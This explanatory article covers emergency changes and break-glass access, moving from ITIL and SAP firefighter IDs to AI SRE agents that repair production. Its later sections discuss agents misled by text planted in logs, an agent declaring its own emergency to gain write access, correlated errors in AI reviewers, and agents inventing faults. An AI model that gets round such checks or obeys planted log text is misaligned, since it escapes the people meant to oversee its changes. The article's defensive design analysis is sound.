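# Emergency changes and break-glass access when AI agents repair production systems

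## What an emergency change is and how the procedure works

An emergency change is a change to a live computer system that staff make before the usual approvals are complete, to stop or prevent a serious failure. The checks that keep ordinary changes safe can take days, and a shop whose payment page has failed loses money every minute. Organisations such as universities, tax offices and online shops therefore let someone act early, often with temporary extra access to the system, and review the work afterwards.

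Emergency change procedures assume that a person carries out every step. An engineer finds the fault, a manager approves the fix, and a colleague reviews the record the next day. That assumption no longer always holds, because AI agents now do part of the engineer's work and can apply some repairs themselves.

### Production, incidents and changes

Engineers call the live systems production, and they build and test changes on separate copies. *IT Change Management, 3rd Edition*, a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), describes the usual path, in which a programmer writes the change in a development environment, testers try it in another, and future users try it in a third before it goes to production. The 4th edition (2026) has since replaced that guide, but the path is ordinary engineering practice and older than either edition.

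An incident is an unplanned interruption of a service or a drop in its quality. ITIL, the guidance from which many IT departments take their vocabulary, defines a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect a service, even indirectly, according to AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*. Editing one number in a settings file is therefore a change. Restoring the old number is also a change, so undoing a bad change needs approval too.

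In most organisations, the person who writes a change is not allowed to approve it, and often is not allowed to deploy it either. Auditors call this segregation of duties. *Streamlining change approval*, from the software delivery research programme DORA, describes the common regulatory form of the rule, in which someone other than the author must approve the change so that nobody controls the whole process. The everyday reason for the rule is that authors tend to miss their own mistakes, because they read what they meant to write. The security reason, given in *Separation of Duties* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of controls, is that a person who wants to abuse their access needs an accomplice.

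The US tax authority, the IRS, divides the work among more roles than most organisations do. Its *2.125.1 Change Management Policy* (2026) requires separate people or roles to initiate, assess, authorise, implement and validate each change. A team of three can't do that. The IIA says an organisation that cannot separate the duties should instead have monitoring that would catch a bad change after the fact.

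### Standard, normal and emergency changes

ITIL sorts changes into three kinds, according to how much approval each one needs.

A standard change is a low-risk job that staff do often and in the same way. Somebody approves the procedure once, and authorised staff can then use it without asking for approval each time. WashU IT, at Washington University in St. Louis, gives virus-signature updates and new computer setup as examples. Virginia Tech calls this a "routine change", and its *Operational Change Management Standard* lets a person, an automated tool or both carry out the approved steps.

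Each normal change gets its own assessment and approval. Riskier changes have traditionally gone to a change advisory board (CAB), a group of managers and specialists who meet on a fixed day. The WashU IT board meets on Wednesdays and must review a change no later than the week before it is due to take place. Any member can block a change, unless an executive director or the chief information officer overrules the board. Customers get at least a week's notice.

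An emergency change can't wait for the usual change process. The IRS reserves the label for changes that resolve or mitigate a Priority 1 or 2 incident or prevent a significant disruption. WashU IT keeps its emergency category for "break/fix only" and has a separate "expedited" category for changes that are urgent only because someone missed the board's deadline or is under pressure from a customer or supplier.

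### The emergency procedure, step by step

Micro Focus's *Emergency Change (process ST 2.4)*, a help page for service-desk software, lists every step of the procedure and the role responsible for it. Universities and governments mostly follow the same order but move or drop some steps.

The emergency change procedure starts with a request for change, the record used to track the fix from start to finish. A coordinator assigns the request to a change owner, who is then responsible for it. Even in an emergency, Brigham Young University's *Change Toolkit* requires the request to include a plan for verifying that the change worked and a contingency plan. Its sample contingency plan is to return to the backup version and notify the people affected if error rates exceed 5% within ten minutes.

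The owner then checks whether the change is an emergency. Micro Focus requires the change to repair a fault that is severely hurting the business, and treats an improvement that the business wants immediately as a normal change with a high priority. Under the University of Adelaide's *Emergency Change Management Process*, a request to fix a fault should include, as evidence, a Priority 1 or 2 incident that the service desk has logged.

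A change's priority usually depends on two scores, impact and urgency. The Government of Ontario's change standard (2020) defines impact as how widely the matter reaches and urgency as the consequences of delay. In the standard's example, a mid-year audit finds a fault in the program that produces employees' annual tax slips. The impact gets the highest score, but the urgency is low because nobody needs the slips at that time of year, so the fault is rated Priority 4, the lowest.

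In *Emergency Changes*, the blogger Joe the IT Guy suggests a plainer test, which is to ask what would happen to the business if nobody made the change. He also advises working out the latest time a fix could start and still prevent the damage, and using the time until then to think. This works well for a disk that will fill up by morning. It helps much less once the damage has started, because every minute spent thinking then prolongs the damage.

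If the case is sound, the owner convenes the emergency change advisory board (ECAB). The Government of British Columbia's *Change Management* describes the ECAB as usually a subset of the full board. In Ontario, it consists of the process manager, the change manager and one to three specialists, and may meet by phone.

The University of Central Florida's emergency change procedure (UCF IT, 2016, last revised in 2023) lists the board's voting members by post, from the director of enterprise systems and operations to the chief information security officer. During office hours, a department manager first approves the request. The change owner then schedules an online meeting, invites every member, and phones or texts them until at least two respond. Members who join hear the case and approve or reject it in the ticketing system. Outside office hours, the Manager on Duty may approve the change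 alone, and can call in the board if unsure.

WashU IT requires a representative of each functional area to approve the change within 24 hours, instead of holding a meeting. The engineer does not have to wait for their approval, so a refusal that arrives after the fix is live can only lead to undoing it or discussing it afterwards. The deadline is still useful because someone from every area has to look at the change within a day, but it is a different safeguard from UCF IT's two votes beforehand.

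Other universities divide the decision differently. At BYU, the service manager approves the change and the emergency board approves it afterwards. Virginia Tech goes furthest in delegating the decision to technical staff. Its standard recommends that the job descriptions of the staff who run the systems include the authority to make emergency changes. Those staff should involve managers in the decision when they can, but the approver named in the record only acknowledges the change afterwards.

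Micro Focus allows reduced testing of an emergency fix and, in extreme cases, none. Ontario allows the same for its fast route and acknowledges that this puts production at more risk. Two other rules partly offset that risk. The IRS requires a validated means of rollback (returning the system to its state before the change), with no exception for emergencies. Virginia Tech tells staff to change only what the situation needs and to leave everything else to a later normal change. These rules probably matter more than the approval rules, since an untested change is much safer when it is small and easy to reverse.

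Once the engineer has made the change, someone checks that the service is working again. At the IRS, this should be someone who did not make the change, where practicable.

Staff can complete the records after the fix, and Micro Focus lets them wait until normal working hours to do so. Elon University's *Change Management Procedures* give them 24 hours from the moment a team member identifies the emergency, and Technology Services at Virginia Commonwealth University does not expect a record before the fix goes in. Ontario's 2020 government standard has a separate class, "latent", for changes that are already live by the time anyone records them. It covers changes linked to an incident and changes that an automated tool has made and then logged.

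The last steps are to review the change and close its record. IRS policy forbids staff to close an emergency change until the review is complete. But under the same policy, the change management system automatically closes any record that has been awaiting review for more than 60 days, unless the process owner approves an exception. As written, the policy could allow an emergency change to be closed without a review.

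### The case against approval boards

ITIL's guidance has become less supportive of boards. Joe the IT Guy quotes the practice guide for ITIL 4, the previous version, which says boards "often become bottlenecks for the organization's value streams" because they delay changes and limit how many get through. He points out that the guide does not mention an ECAB. He remembers that ECABs often rubber-stamped changes to protect the change manager from blame.

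ITIL 4 instead has a "change authority", which Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university summary of the guidance, explains as the person or group that authorises a given type of change. For many normal changes, this can be a colleague who reviews the work, supported by automated tests. Emergency changes still need a change authority, so the criticism of the meeting does not remove the need for someone's approval.

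DORA's 2019 State of DevOps Report found that requiring approval from an outside board or a senior manager made software delivery worse. It found no evidence that more formal outside review is associated with fewer failed changes. The proposed explanation is that teams that wait longer for approval release more changes at once, and a bigger release is more likely to break something. The research covered approval in general and didn't measure what two board members on a phone call add during an outage, when nobody is saving up a large batch. DORA recommends making the regular process fast and reliable enough to handle emergencies too.

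Forrester's *The New Change Management* counters that coordination, risk reduction and an audit trail are still legitimate aims, even if the fortnightly board is a poor way to achieve them. That seems right, and it is consistent with the newest ITIL. According to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained*, Version 5 was announced in January 2026, and its definition of change enablement still includes assessing risks and authorising changes. Detailed practice guides were due in the second half of the year. Working procedures lag behind the new version. The IRS and Virginia Tech documents, both from June 2026, cite ITIL 4.

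### What an emergency does not relax

An emergency alters the order and speed of the steps and the amount of testing. It can also loosen the segregation of duties. Where strict separation is not feasible, the IRS accepts compensating controls if staff document and justify the deviation and a review follows.

An emergency change must still be recorded, even if the record is made late. It also needs a named approver. Even Virginia Tech, which has the loosest approval rule of the group, requires a name in the approver field. Of the requirements that remain, review varies the most. The IRS requires a review, while Elon University lets its board decide whether to hold one, although someone from the department responsible must attend the board's next meeting to discuss the change.

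### Approval and access are separate permissions

An engineer with an approved fix may still be unable to apply it, because approval gives permission to make the change but not the technical access needed to make it. NIST's catalogue covers approval and access in separate controls. *CM-3* requires the organisation to review a proposed change, approve or disapprove it, and keep a record. *Access Restrictions for Change* allows only qualified and authorised people to access the system to make changes.

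A person can have either permission without the other. An engineer with a signed approval can't end the outage if their account is read-only. An administrator with full access may be able to end it in a minute, but the change is unauthorised if nobody has approved it.

Many organisations don't let everyday accounts change production, for much the same reason that they don't let authors approve their own work. An emergency change then requires temporary access as well as approval, and some organisations keep special privileged accounts for staff to borrow. Approval covers one change and has no further use once that change is made, but access lasts until it expires or someone revokes it, and a tired engineer who has just restored the service may well forget to do so.

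### An agent finds the fault at 02:18

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping production systems running. An SRE agent is an AI agent that does part of this work by investigating incidents and proposing or applying fixes. Microsoft's *Overview of Azure SRE Agent* describes a commercial agent that connects to monitoring tools, incident systems and code repositories, and can run any operation available through the command line of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

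When Microsoft released the agent to all customers in 2026, it reported more than 1,300 agents at work on its own services and more than 35,000 incidents mitigated. Teams can set the agent to recommend actions or to carry them out within limits. The incident total does not separate the two, so it cannot be used to tell how often an agent changed production without a person agreeing first.

In an invented example, an online shop keeps a pool of 200 open database connections. Each order borrows a connection to check stock or record a payment, then returns it. At 01:55 a setting change cuts the pool from 200 to 20. Once all 20 are in use, new orders have to wait. The queue grows, waiting orders time out, and at 02:10 the checkout fails. From then on the shop loses $500 a minute. An SRE agent receives the alert and at 02:18 traces the failure to the 01:55 change. The obvious fix is to set the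 pool back to 200. The agent pages the on-call engineer, who answers at 02:30.

The outage has cost $4,000 by 02:18 and $10,000 by 02:30. The additional $6,000 is lost while a correct diagnosis goes unused until someone wakes up.

This is an emergency. On the Ontario grid, a full outage of a critical system that affects many customers is Priority 1. If the fix were handled as a normal change, it would wait for a board that meets weekly, and a week of outage at this rate costs a little over $5 million. Under the UCF IT rules, the Manager on Duty could approve the fix alone, but would have to be awake to do so. Under the WashU IT rules, an engineer could apply the fix at once and collect the approvals over the following day, but an engineer would have to be available to do it.

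The shop could also have approved "restore the last working pool size" in advance as a standard change, so that nobody would need to declare an emergency. Suppose it has not, and the agent's account can read the setting but not write it. At 02:18 the agent has identified the right fix but has neither approval to make the change nor write access to the setting.

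## Firefighter IDs and break-glass accounts for people

The engineer the shop's agent wakes may also lack write access to the pool setting. The usual solution is break-glass access, a powerful account or permission that staff use only in an emergency and that leaves a log for someone to review. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Break Glass Process*, written for the ministry's digital staff, traces the name to breaking the glass to pull a fire alarm.

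SAP, whose software many large companies use for accounting, purchasing and payroll, sells a detailed version of this arrangement called Emergency Access Management. It is part of SAP Access Control, which governs who may do what in a company's SAP systems. A successor release was due for general sale in the third quarter of 2026, according to ERP Today's *SAP GRC for SAP HANA Update Signals Real-Time Processing Shift*. The details below come from version 12.0 and earlier.

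### Firefighter, ID, owner and controller

In SAP's training lesson *Preparing Emergency Access Management*, a firefighter is a person who has to do something outside their normal job. The firefighter borrows a firefighter ID, a separate account with elevated privileges in the system that needs fixing. The ID's owner decides who may borrow it, and its controller reads the log of what the firefighter did.

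An emergency can be an accounting error as well as an outage. SAP's *Emergency Access Request* gives the example of an accountant who has to correct a closed period because the accounting department entered documents wrongly. The accountant requests a firefighter ID to reopen the period, fix the entry and close the period again.

Owners and controllers should come from the part of the business that the ID affects most, according to Mastering SAP's *Turn Emergency Access Management into an Auditable Centralized Process*, a walkthrough of release 10.0 by an SAP manager. Someone in finance would notice an odd entry in a closed period, while a system administrator might see only that the transaction ran without errors.

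### One session from request to sign-off

The accountant submits a request for "Superuser Access", naming the firefighter ID and the start and end dates. The request goes to the owner, who is usually the only approver. Once the request is approved, the accountant can open sessions at any time until the end date without asking the owner again.

To start a firefighter session, the accountant opens a launch screen, picks the ID and chooses a reason code, such as "Quarter End Closing", from a list that administrators maintain. In release 10.0, the accountant also enters more detail about the reason and the actions they expect to take. Later versions can also require a ticket number from the company's ticketing system, according to SAP PRESS's *10 Enhanced EAM Firefighter Features in SAP Access Control 12.0*. The ticket is an improvement because it links the session to a record of the fault that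 someone else may have written.

A new window then opens under the firefighter ID. Only one person can use the ID at a time, so it shows red to everyone else. In release 10.0, a colleague who urgently needs the same ID can message the person using it or end that person's session. If the job needs an extra step, the firefighter can add it to the stated activities during the session.

In recent versions the session ends when the firefighter presses a logoff button. People forget to press it, so SAP recommends running a clean-up job every ten minutes to force the logout.

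Access Control collects the logs from the target system and passes them to the controller. According to SAP's *Monitoring the Emergency Access Session*, the controller can use a workflow to sign off the session, send it back to the firefighter with a question, or forward it to another approver. Companies can instead email the log to the controller or leave the controller to look it up, but then they have no proof that anyone read it. Mastering SAP recommends the workflow for that reason.

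### What the logs show

SAP Access Control can collect five logs for a session:

| Log | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Transaction log | Which SAP transactions (built-in functions) the firefighter ran |
| Change log | Which fields changed, with the old and new values |
| System log | Use of the debugger to replace values in a running program |
| Security audit log | Security events that the company has chosen to record |
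| Operating system command log | Changes to operating system commands |

The change log is probably the most useful to a controller. In SAP's example, it shows a supplier's house number and phone number before and after the session. The shop's repair would be one line in such a log, showing the pool size change from 20 to 200.

Access Control copies these logs from the target system, so any log that nobody switched on there will be missing from the report. An important example is direct changes to database tables, which SAP systems do not log by default, according to SAP PRESS's *Emergency Access Management with SAP GRC*. The firefighter log also records changes but not viewing. If a firefighter opens the whole company's salary records and alters nothing, the controller may see which transaction they ran but not what they read. When the firefighter works through a web browser, SAP offers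 no detailed log.

### Borrowing an account or adding a role

When someone uses a firefighter ID, the target system's change history records the ID, not the person. To find out who reopened an accounting period, an auditor has to look up who had the ID at that time.

SAP also offers a role-based version, in which an administrator adds an extra role to the firefighter's own account for a limited period. The firefighter logs on with that account, and the change history records changes under their name. When they run a transaction from the extra role, the system treats it as a firefighter session. A company has to choose between the two versions, and Mastering SAP suggests that most choose IDs.

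The role-based version makes it easier to see who did what, but it adds the extra privileges to a person's everyday account, where they might use them without noticing that they have begun an emergency session. That is less likely with a borrowed ID, because the person has to open a separate session deliberately.

### Access assigned in advance or requested on the night

Suppose the shop's on-call engineer needs a firefighter ID to change the pool setting. If she already has one assigned when she answers at 02:30, she can log on immediately. If she has to request it and the owner takes 20 minutes to wake up and approve, the shop loses another $10,000.

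Getting access may take longer than twenty minutes. At the Ministry of Justice, the team that grants emergency access first checks the requester's account with people authorised to approve the request, which can take "days, weeks or months". The team asks other units to agree in advance who is authorised and how to verify them. Firefighter IDs can also cause delays, because only one person can use each ID at a time. Mastering SAP's *Overcome a Top Auditing Issue with Superuser Privilege Management*, which covers an older release, recommends giving staff several IDs with the same privileges so they don't have to wait for one another.

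But access assigned in advance tends to last. SAP's *Is it possible to limit the Valid To date* describes users who could request an end date beyond the company's default period. In release 10.0, an assignment with no end date and no default period ran until 31 December 9999. Administrators can also assign an ID without approval.

When the owner approves access for a month, they approve a person and a period without knowing what emergencies will follow. Only the controller checks whether a particular session was justified, and does so after the work is done. For on-call staff, advance assignment with a short end date still seems the better choice, but it relies on controllers reading the logs.

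### Why a firefighter cannot own or control the same ID

SAP's *Firefighter user and controller/owner cannot be the same person* describes how SAP Access Control shows an error and blocks the save if an administrator tries to assign a firefighter ID to its own owner or controller. A reply to J's (2014) question on an SAP forum explains that a firefighter who was also the owner would approve their own access, and one who was also the controller would approve their own log. Segregation of duties thus applies to access as well as to changes.

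The refusal is less absolute than the error message suggests, because two settings, 4013 and 4014, let owners and controllers request the IDs they are responsible for. Roy (2016) described a man who was both owner and controller of an ID but was not listed as one of its firefighters. He requested the ID, received his own request for approval, approved it and logged on. The suggested remedy was to set 4013 to "NO".

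Another company, described in the replies to J, assigned two controllers to one ID and had each review the other's sessions. The software still allowed either controller to sign off on their own sessions, so the control depended on both following the arrangement.

SAP's support note *Firefighter ID Owners can be assigned as Firefighter for the same ID* describes a problem in which the system let the owner of an ID also be assigned as its firefighter. Another note, *Unable to set up a user who used to have the FFID*, describes the system refusing to make someone owner and controller of an ID because they had used it in the past. An auditor would do well to check the two settings and who signed off each log.

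### Accounts for when the login system fails

A firefighter has to log on before borrowing an ID. If Access Control is down, they can use a launch screen that SAP provides on the target system, but not if the company's identity provider, the service that checks who people are, has failed and nobody can sign in. For that case, organisations keep a second kind of break-glass account, called a lockout account, which works without the normal login system.

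Microsoft lists several ways to get locked out of Entra ID, its identity service. A phone network outage can stop administrators from receiving their sign-in codes. The last person with full administrator rights can leave. A company can also lock itself out if administrators need approval to activate their role and only administrators with an active role can give it.

Microsoft recommends at least two break-glass accounts. They should exist only in the cloud, so that they don't depend on the company's own login servers, and should permanently hold Global Administrator, the most powerful role. They should sign in by a different method from the everyday administrator accounts, preferably with a passkey. Companies should exempt them from access policies that could block a sign-in, since one badly written policy can lock out everybody else.

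Break-glass accounts normally belong to no individual, and their credentials go in fireproof safes in separate places. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, a page of workshop material, adds that opening the safe should take more than one person. It also suggests exempting one account from multifactor sign-in, but Microsoft's main guidance requires it and should take precedence.

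Every sign-in should trigger a critical-severity alert to other administrators. The company then reviews whether the sign-in was a drill, a real emergency or misuse. At least every 90 days, and whenever the relevant staff change, the company should test that authorised people can sign in and perform administrative tasks, and that the alert goes off.

AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* gives similar advice for Amazon's cloud. In its example, a company's identity provider is down for four hours while the company needs to raise its server limit to handle a surge of customers. AWS recommends creating a separate emergency account and its permissions beforehand, because the tools for creating them may also be unavailable.

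AWS lets companies either give each emergency administrator their own login or have them share the account's all-powerful "root" login. With individual logins, the company can see who acted but has more passwords to manage. With the shared login, it has to check its password vault's log to find out who took the password. Firefighter IDs have the same weakness, which becomes more serious when software uses the ID.

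### When the agent is down

A company that relies on agents for repairs also needs a way for people to take over when an agent fails, which can happen through no fault of the company. On 23 November 2026, many of Anthropic's Claude models returned errors at the same time, for 1 hour 18 minutes according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). If the shop's checkout had failed when the errors began and the shop had waited for its agent, it would have lost up to $39,000. The loss could have been smaller because Anthropic reported elevated errors, not a complete outage, and announced a fix after 18 minutes.

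A second model provider would help, but not always, because several providers can have problems on the same day. *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down for several users globally* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that users of all three services had problems on 3 September 2026, according to the outage-tracking site Downdetector.

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends writing a runbook for each critical process that depends on an agent, with the manual steps, the credentials they require, the main and backup contacts, and the conditions for handing the work back to the agent. According to AWS, the most dangerous mistake is storing the runbook on a system that depends on the same infrastructure as the agent, because staff can't read it during the outage. On-call staff should have offline copies.

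The runbook also needs a clear trigger so that nobody debates whether to take over. AWS's examples are an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, or a complete failure of the agent infrastructure for five minutes. With the checkout already down, those waits would cost the shop $7,500 and $2,500. The shop would do better to have its monitoring system page an engineer directly as soon as the checkout fails. In the invented incident, the agent does the paging, so the engineer would not have been paged if the agent had been down at 02:10.

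AWS recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter, in which staff talk through the runbook without carrying it out, and a full drill on a non-production system every six months. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* lists full drills only at the fourth of five maturity levels, and tabletop exercises are enough to reach the third. That seems too lenient for a company whose agents make most of the repairs, since its engineers get little other practice. The shop could set the pool to 20 on a test copy, switch off the agent and time how long an engineer takes to find the fault, get access and restore the setting.

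### What fails when the firefighter is an agent

The shop could also assign a firefighter ID to the agent. The agent could then log on at 02:18, and a fix then would save the $6,000 the shop would otherwise lose while the engineer sleeps. But SAP's arrangement relies in several ways on the firefighter being a person.

A session record links the firefighter ID to one user account, which is enough to identify a person. But an agent account may cover many runs (a run is one piece of work from start to finish), some of them simultaneous and perhaps on different models. The record would show that the agent changed the pool, but not which run did it or what that run had been asked to do.

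*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey, found that 43% of organisations use shared or generic service accounts for agents and 36% give an agent its own identity, with many doing both. It also found that 68% could not tell an agent's actions from a person's "very clearly", though 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action to its context or whoever initiated it. The survey's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), overstates the 68% result by leaving out "very". The survey's sponsor sells identity management for agents. Even an agent with its own identity needs a separate identifier for each run, and ideally credentials that cover only that run's task.

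The reason code is weaker too, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any access, needed or not. *SAP GRC for SAP S/4HANA Cloud Private Edition* (Maeder, 2025), a product roadmap, lists "auto-generating justifications" among the planned features for ordinary access requests. SAP also lists a partner's product with a chatbot for requesting firefighter access and AI summaries of what firefighters did. Software could therefore end up writing both the request and the account of the session.

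People also choose careless reason codes, but a controller can ask a person the next day what they were thinking. By then the agent's run is over, and a new run would have to construct an answer from the records. Records the agent did not write, such as the 02:10 alert and the record of the 01:55 setting change, are better evidence. A required ticket number helps only if the agent didn't open the ticket.

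Reviewers can also have too much to read. SAPinsider describes an Indian conglomerate with more than 5,000 firefighter sessions a month, where review had become a "checkbox exercise". At five minutes a session, reading them all would take over 400 hours a month. Agents could easily make this worse, because an agent can run hundreds of commands while it investigates a single fault. SAP's *Firefighter Log Summary Report too much technical for FF Controllers* suggests that the reports can be hard to understand even for people who have time to read them.

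The conglomerate installed a bot that closes sessions with no risky activity and sends the rest to a controller. In the second month, the bot closed 1,282 of 1,520 logs, leaving 238, few enough for people to read. The article is promotional and its figures are inconsistent. It says the bot handled about 80% of logs at first, but the 3,395 it closed in four weeks are 68% of 5,000. SAPinsider's *How Automation Addresses Critical Gaps in SAP GRC* describes the same vendor's agent closing logs before a controller sees them, so no controller will catch anything its rules miss.

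A long log can also omit important information. SAP's firefighter log, for example, doesn't record what the firefighter looked at. When an agent makes a bad repair, a misleading file or message that it read may be the whole explanation.

The shop might make a second agent the controller. SAP's check concerns user accounts, so it would presumably accept two agents that run the same model under separate accounts. Whether the second agent counts as a separate party depends on how often the two make the same mistakes.

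Research on AI judges, models that grade other models' answers, gives a rough idea of how much evidence several models provide when their errors are correlated. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the judges provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 in a panel of nine, making it worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation, 0.21, and valued ten judges at about 3.5 independent ones. For two judges with a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives the equivalent of 1.4 independent judges.

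Using a different model for the review probably helps a little, though a second copy of the same model also finds some new defects. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured a 52.2% overlap between the defects found by reviewers on the same model, against 37–46% for reviewers on different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a result that is more worrying for a controller. A model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, because it marked wrong answers as right when it would have given the same wrong answer.

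None of these studies tested the review of firefighter sessions, so their exact numbers may not apply here. But the shared errors are a good reason not to count a second copy of the agent's model as an independent controller. Security is another reason, because text planted in a log to mislead the agent could also mislead a reviewer that reads the same log. For the pool repair, a more independent check would be a fixed rule that compares the new value with the one in force before 01:55, or an engineer who looks at that one line.

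## Deciding who declares the emergency and who approves the fix

Break-glass access is for emergencies, so someone has to decide when there is one. In most written procedures, a person decides by scoring a ticket's priority. Once an agent watches production, the agent could decide instead, or a fixed alert condition could trigger the declaration automatically. In the invented incident, the alert could trigger it at 02:10, the agent could declare the emergency at 02:18, and a person could do so at 02:30.

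### A person, a fixed alert or the agent

A person knows things that aren't in the monitoring data. The on-call engineer may remember that a colleague is testing the checkout that night, or that a sale starts at 06:00. A person can also answer for the decision the next day, but the decision has to wait until that person wakes up.

A fixed alert condition is a rule that somebody writes in advance, such as "more than half of all checkouts have failed for two minutes". Azure SRE Agent normally starts from such an alert. According to Microsoft's *Incident management*, the agent takes incidents from the company's Azure Monitor service unless a team connects another source. In one Microsoft demonstration, the alert fired when a machine's processor use stayed above 85% for five minutes. A rule like this applies the same way at any hour, and people can debate it before an emergency. But it covers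 only the failures that the person who wrote it thought of, and it may also fire when nothing is wrong, since a processor at 90% may just be busy.

An agent can assemble evidence that no existing rule covers. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie describes a New Year's Eve when Anthropic's servers were returning errors. Claude traced the errors to about 200 accounts, all sending exactly 22 images, then found roughly 4,000 accounts with the same registration pattern and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have filed a bug report and not paged the account abuse team.

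The same talk also includes an example of Claude misdiagnosing a failure. When a cache in Anthropic's system fails, the servers have to redo a lot of work, so requests roughly double just as the errors appear. Claude repeatedly mistook this for a surge in demand and recommended more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times.

Agents also diagnose faults that don't exist. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) gave three agents fault reports about emulated computer networks, including 72 about healthy networks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, diagnosed a fault in 11% of the healthy networks, and SADE, a specialised troubleshooting agent, in 24%. The agents tended to keep looking until they found a harmless condition that could pass for a cause. Vague reports misled them more than confidently wrong ones, apparently because an agent can check a device or address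 that a report names.

Under pressure, agents may report far more incidents than they can handle. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on live test applications while about sixty faults arrived within an hour. The agents had to work out from the alerts when each fault had begun. As the faults piled up, one agent went from an average of 13 incident reports per two-minute turn to 152, while the number of repairs it attempted hardly changed. At that rate, a company that let every report open an emergency would have had more than 70 a minute, though the schedule was much harsher than a normal night and newer models have since overtaken the one in that run.

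For most companies, a fixed alert condition is probably the best default way to declare an emergency. If an emergency doesn't meet that condition, the agent can still ask a person to declare it.

### When the agent's own declaration gives it access

Suppose the shop let its agent declare emergencies, and each declaration gave the agent write access. The agent would find the fault, declare the emergency and get the access it needs for its own fix. It would in effect approve its own access, as a firefighter would if they owned the ID they borrowed.

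This is a problem even if nobody has tampered with the agent. Its task is to restore the checkout, but its account is read-only, and declaring an emergency would give it write access. In a borderline case, that may well lead it to declare one.

Letting an agent declare its own emergencies also defeats a useful security check. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated 26 types of attack on a large company, including an approval by several people that came through within seconds and an insider using break-glass access when there was no incident. Security staff can catch the insider by comparing break-glass sessions with incident records. But if an agent can open incidents, every session it starts will have a matching record.

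The remedy is to give the agent no control over the system that declares the emergency. At the shop, the monitoring system would count failed checkouts and declare the emergency at 02:10, and the agent's account would have no permission to edit the alert rules or the counts. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents for network and IT operations, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) recommend applying the same principle more generally, by pairing each level of autonomy with checks that the agent cannot bypass.

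Canale's simulation gives some evidence that applying a fixed rule before the model decides helps. Language models that could close security alerts removed 90% of the false alarms but also dismissed 31–44% of the real attacks they saw. Canale then added a policy that sent the riskiest alerts straight to human analysts. In three runs, the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left for it to judge, but it dismissed four in three further runs. Closing a security alert is a different decision from declaring an outage, but in both cases the rule means the model doesn't decide the clearest cases.

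### False emergencies

An attacker might want the shop to declare an emergency, because approval is quicker then and access is wider. Anyone who can plant text in the logs an agent reads, or trigger the alerts that start it, could try to provoke one. They may not need to break in, because logs routinely record text that visitors' software sends. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that, for this reason, a language model should treat logs as untrusted input. Planted text could persuade an agent that a fault exists, or steer it towards a particular fix.

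A rule that counts failed checkouts is harder to manipulate with text, because it doesn't interpret any. But it doesn't protect against an attacker who can cause real failures. The emergency is then genuine, but the attacker has chosen its timing, so a true alert is not evidence that the proposed fix is safe.

The shop can limit the damage from a false emergency by keeping the agent's emergency powers narrow. If the agent can only restore the last working pool size, an attacker achieves very little by provoking an emergency, and so has much less reason to try than if the agent could make any change to production.

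### Run modes in Azure SRE Agent

Approving the fix is a separate decision from declaring the emergency. In Azure SRE Agent, the run mode determines whether a person must approve a change, according to Microsoft's *Run Modes*. In Review mode, the agent investigates, proposes a change and waits for someone to press Approve or Deny. Only users with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve. In Autonomous mode, the agent makes the change immediately and reports what it did.

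Review mode requires approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure, such as restarting a service. The agent can send emails, post to Teams and query outside data sources without approval, unless the team adds separate rules for those tools.

In October 2025, Microsoft wrote that the agent by default never made changes to Azure resources without explicit human approval. The documentation still matched that description in March 2026, but by October 2026 it had changed in two ways:

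| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Default for incident response plans | Review | Autonomous |
| Default for scheduled tasks | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Default for the agent's global mode | Review | Review |
| Effect of the global mode | A ceiling: under Review, plans and tasks can use only Review | A fallback for plans and tasks with no mode of their own |
| Recommended for production incidents | Review | Review |

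Both changes were already in the June version of Microsoft's *Run modes*. In the March version, Microsoft wrote that most teams left the global mode at Review and set a few trusted triggers to Autonomous, although the ceiling described in the same version should have prevented this.

The change to the global mode may matter more than the new default. In March, setting the global mode to Review meant that every response plan needed approval before acting. Under the October rules, a plan set to Autonomous acts without approval even if the global mode is Review. An administrator who learned the product in March could easily miss this, so it is worth checking each plan's mode.

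Anyone who deliberately sets a plan to Autonomous approves all later fixes under it in advance, much like approving a standard change once. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends recording each extension of an agent's authority against the person who decided on it. With Autonomous as the default, a team can create a plan without looking at the setting, so there may be no such person to record.

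Under the new default, an agent still needs write permission to change production. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, a new agent can only read until someone grants it that permission. Without it, the agent asks an administrator for temporary access, even in Autonomous mode. The shop's read-only agent would therefore have had to wait for a person at 02:18 in either mode.

Microsoft advises teams to start with Review, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and switch to Autonomous for the patterns they always approve. This is sensible for faults that happen every day, but a checkout outage may not happen once in four weeks. People may also approve fixes out of habit, so it would be better to count how many of the approved fixes worked.

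### When it pays to wait for a person

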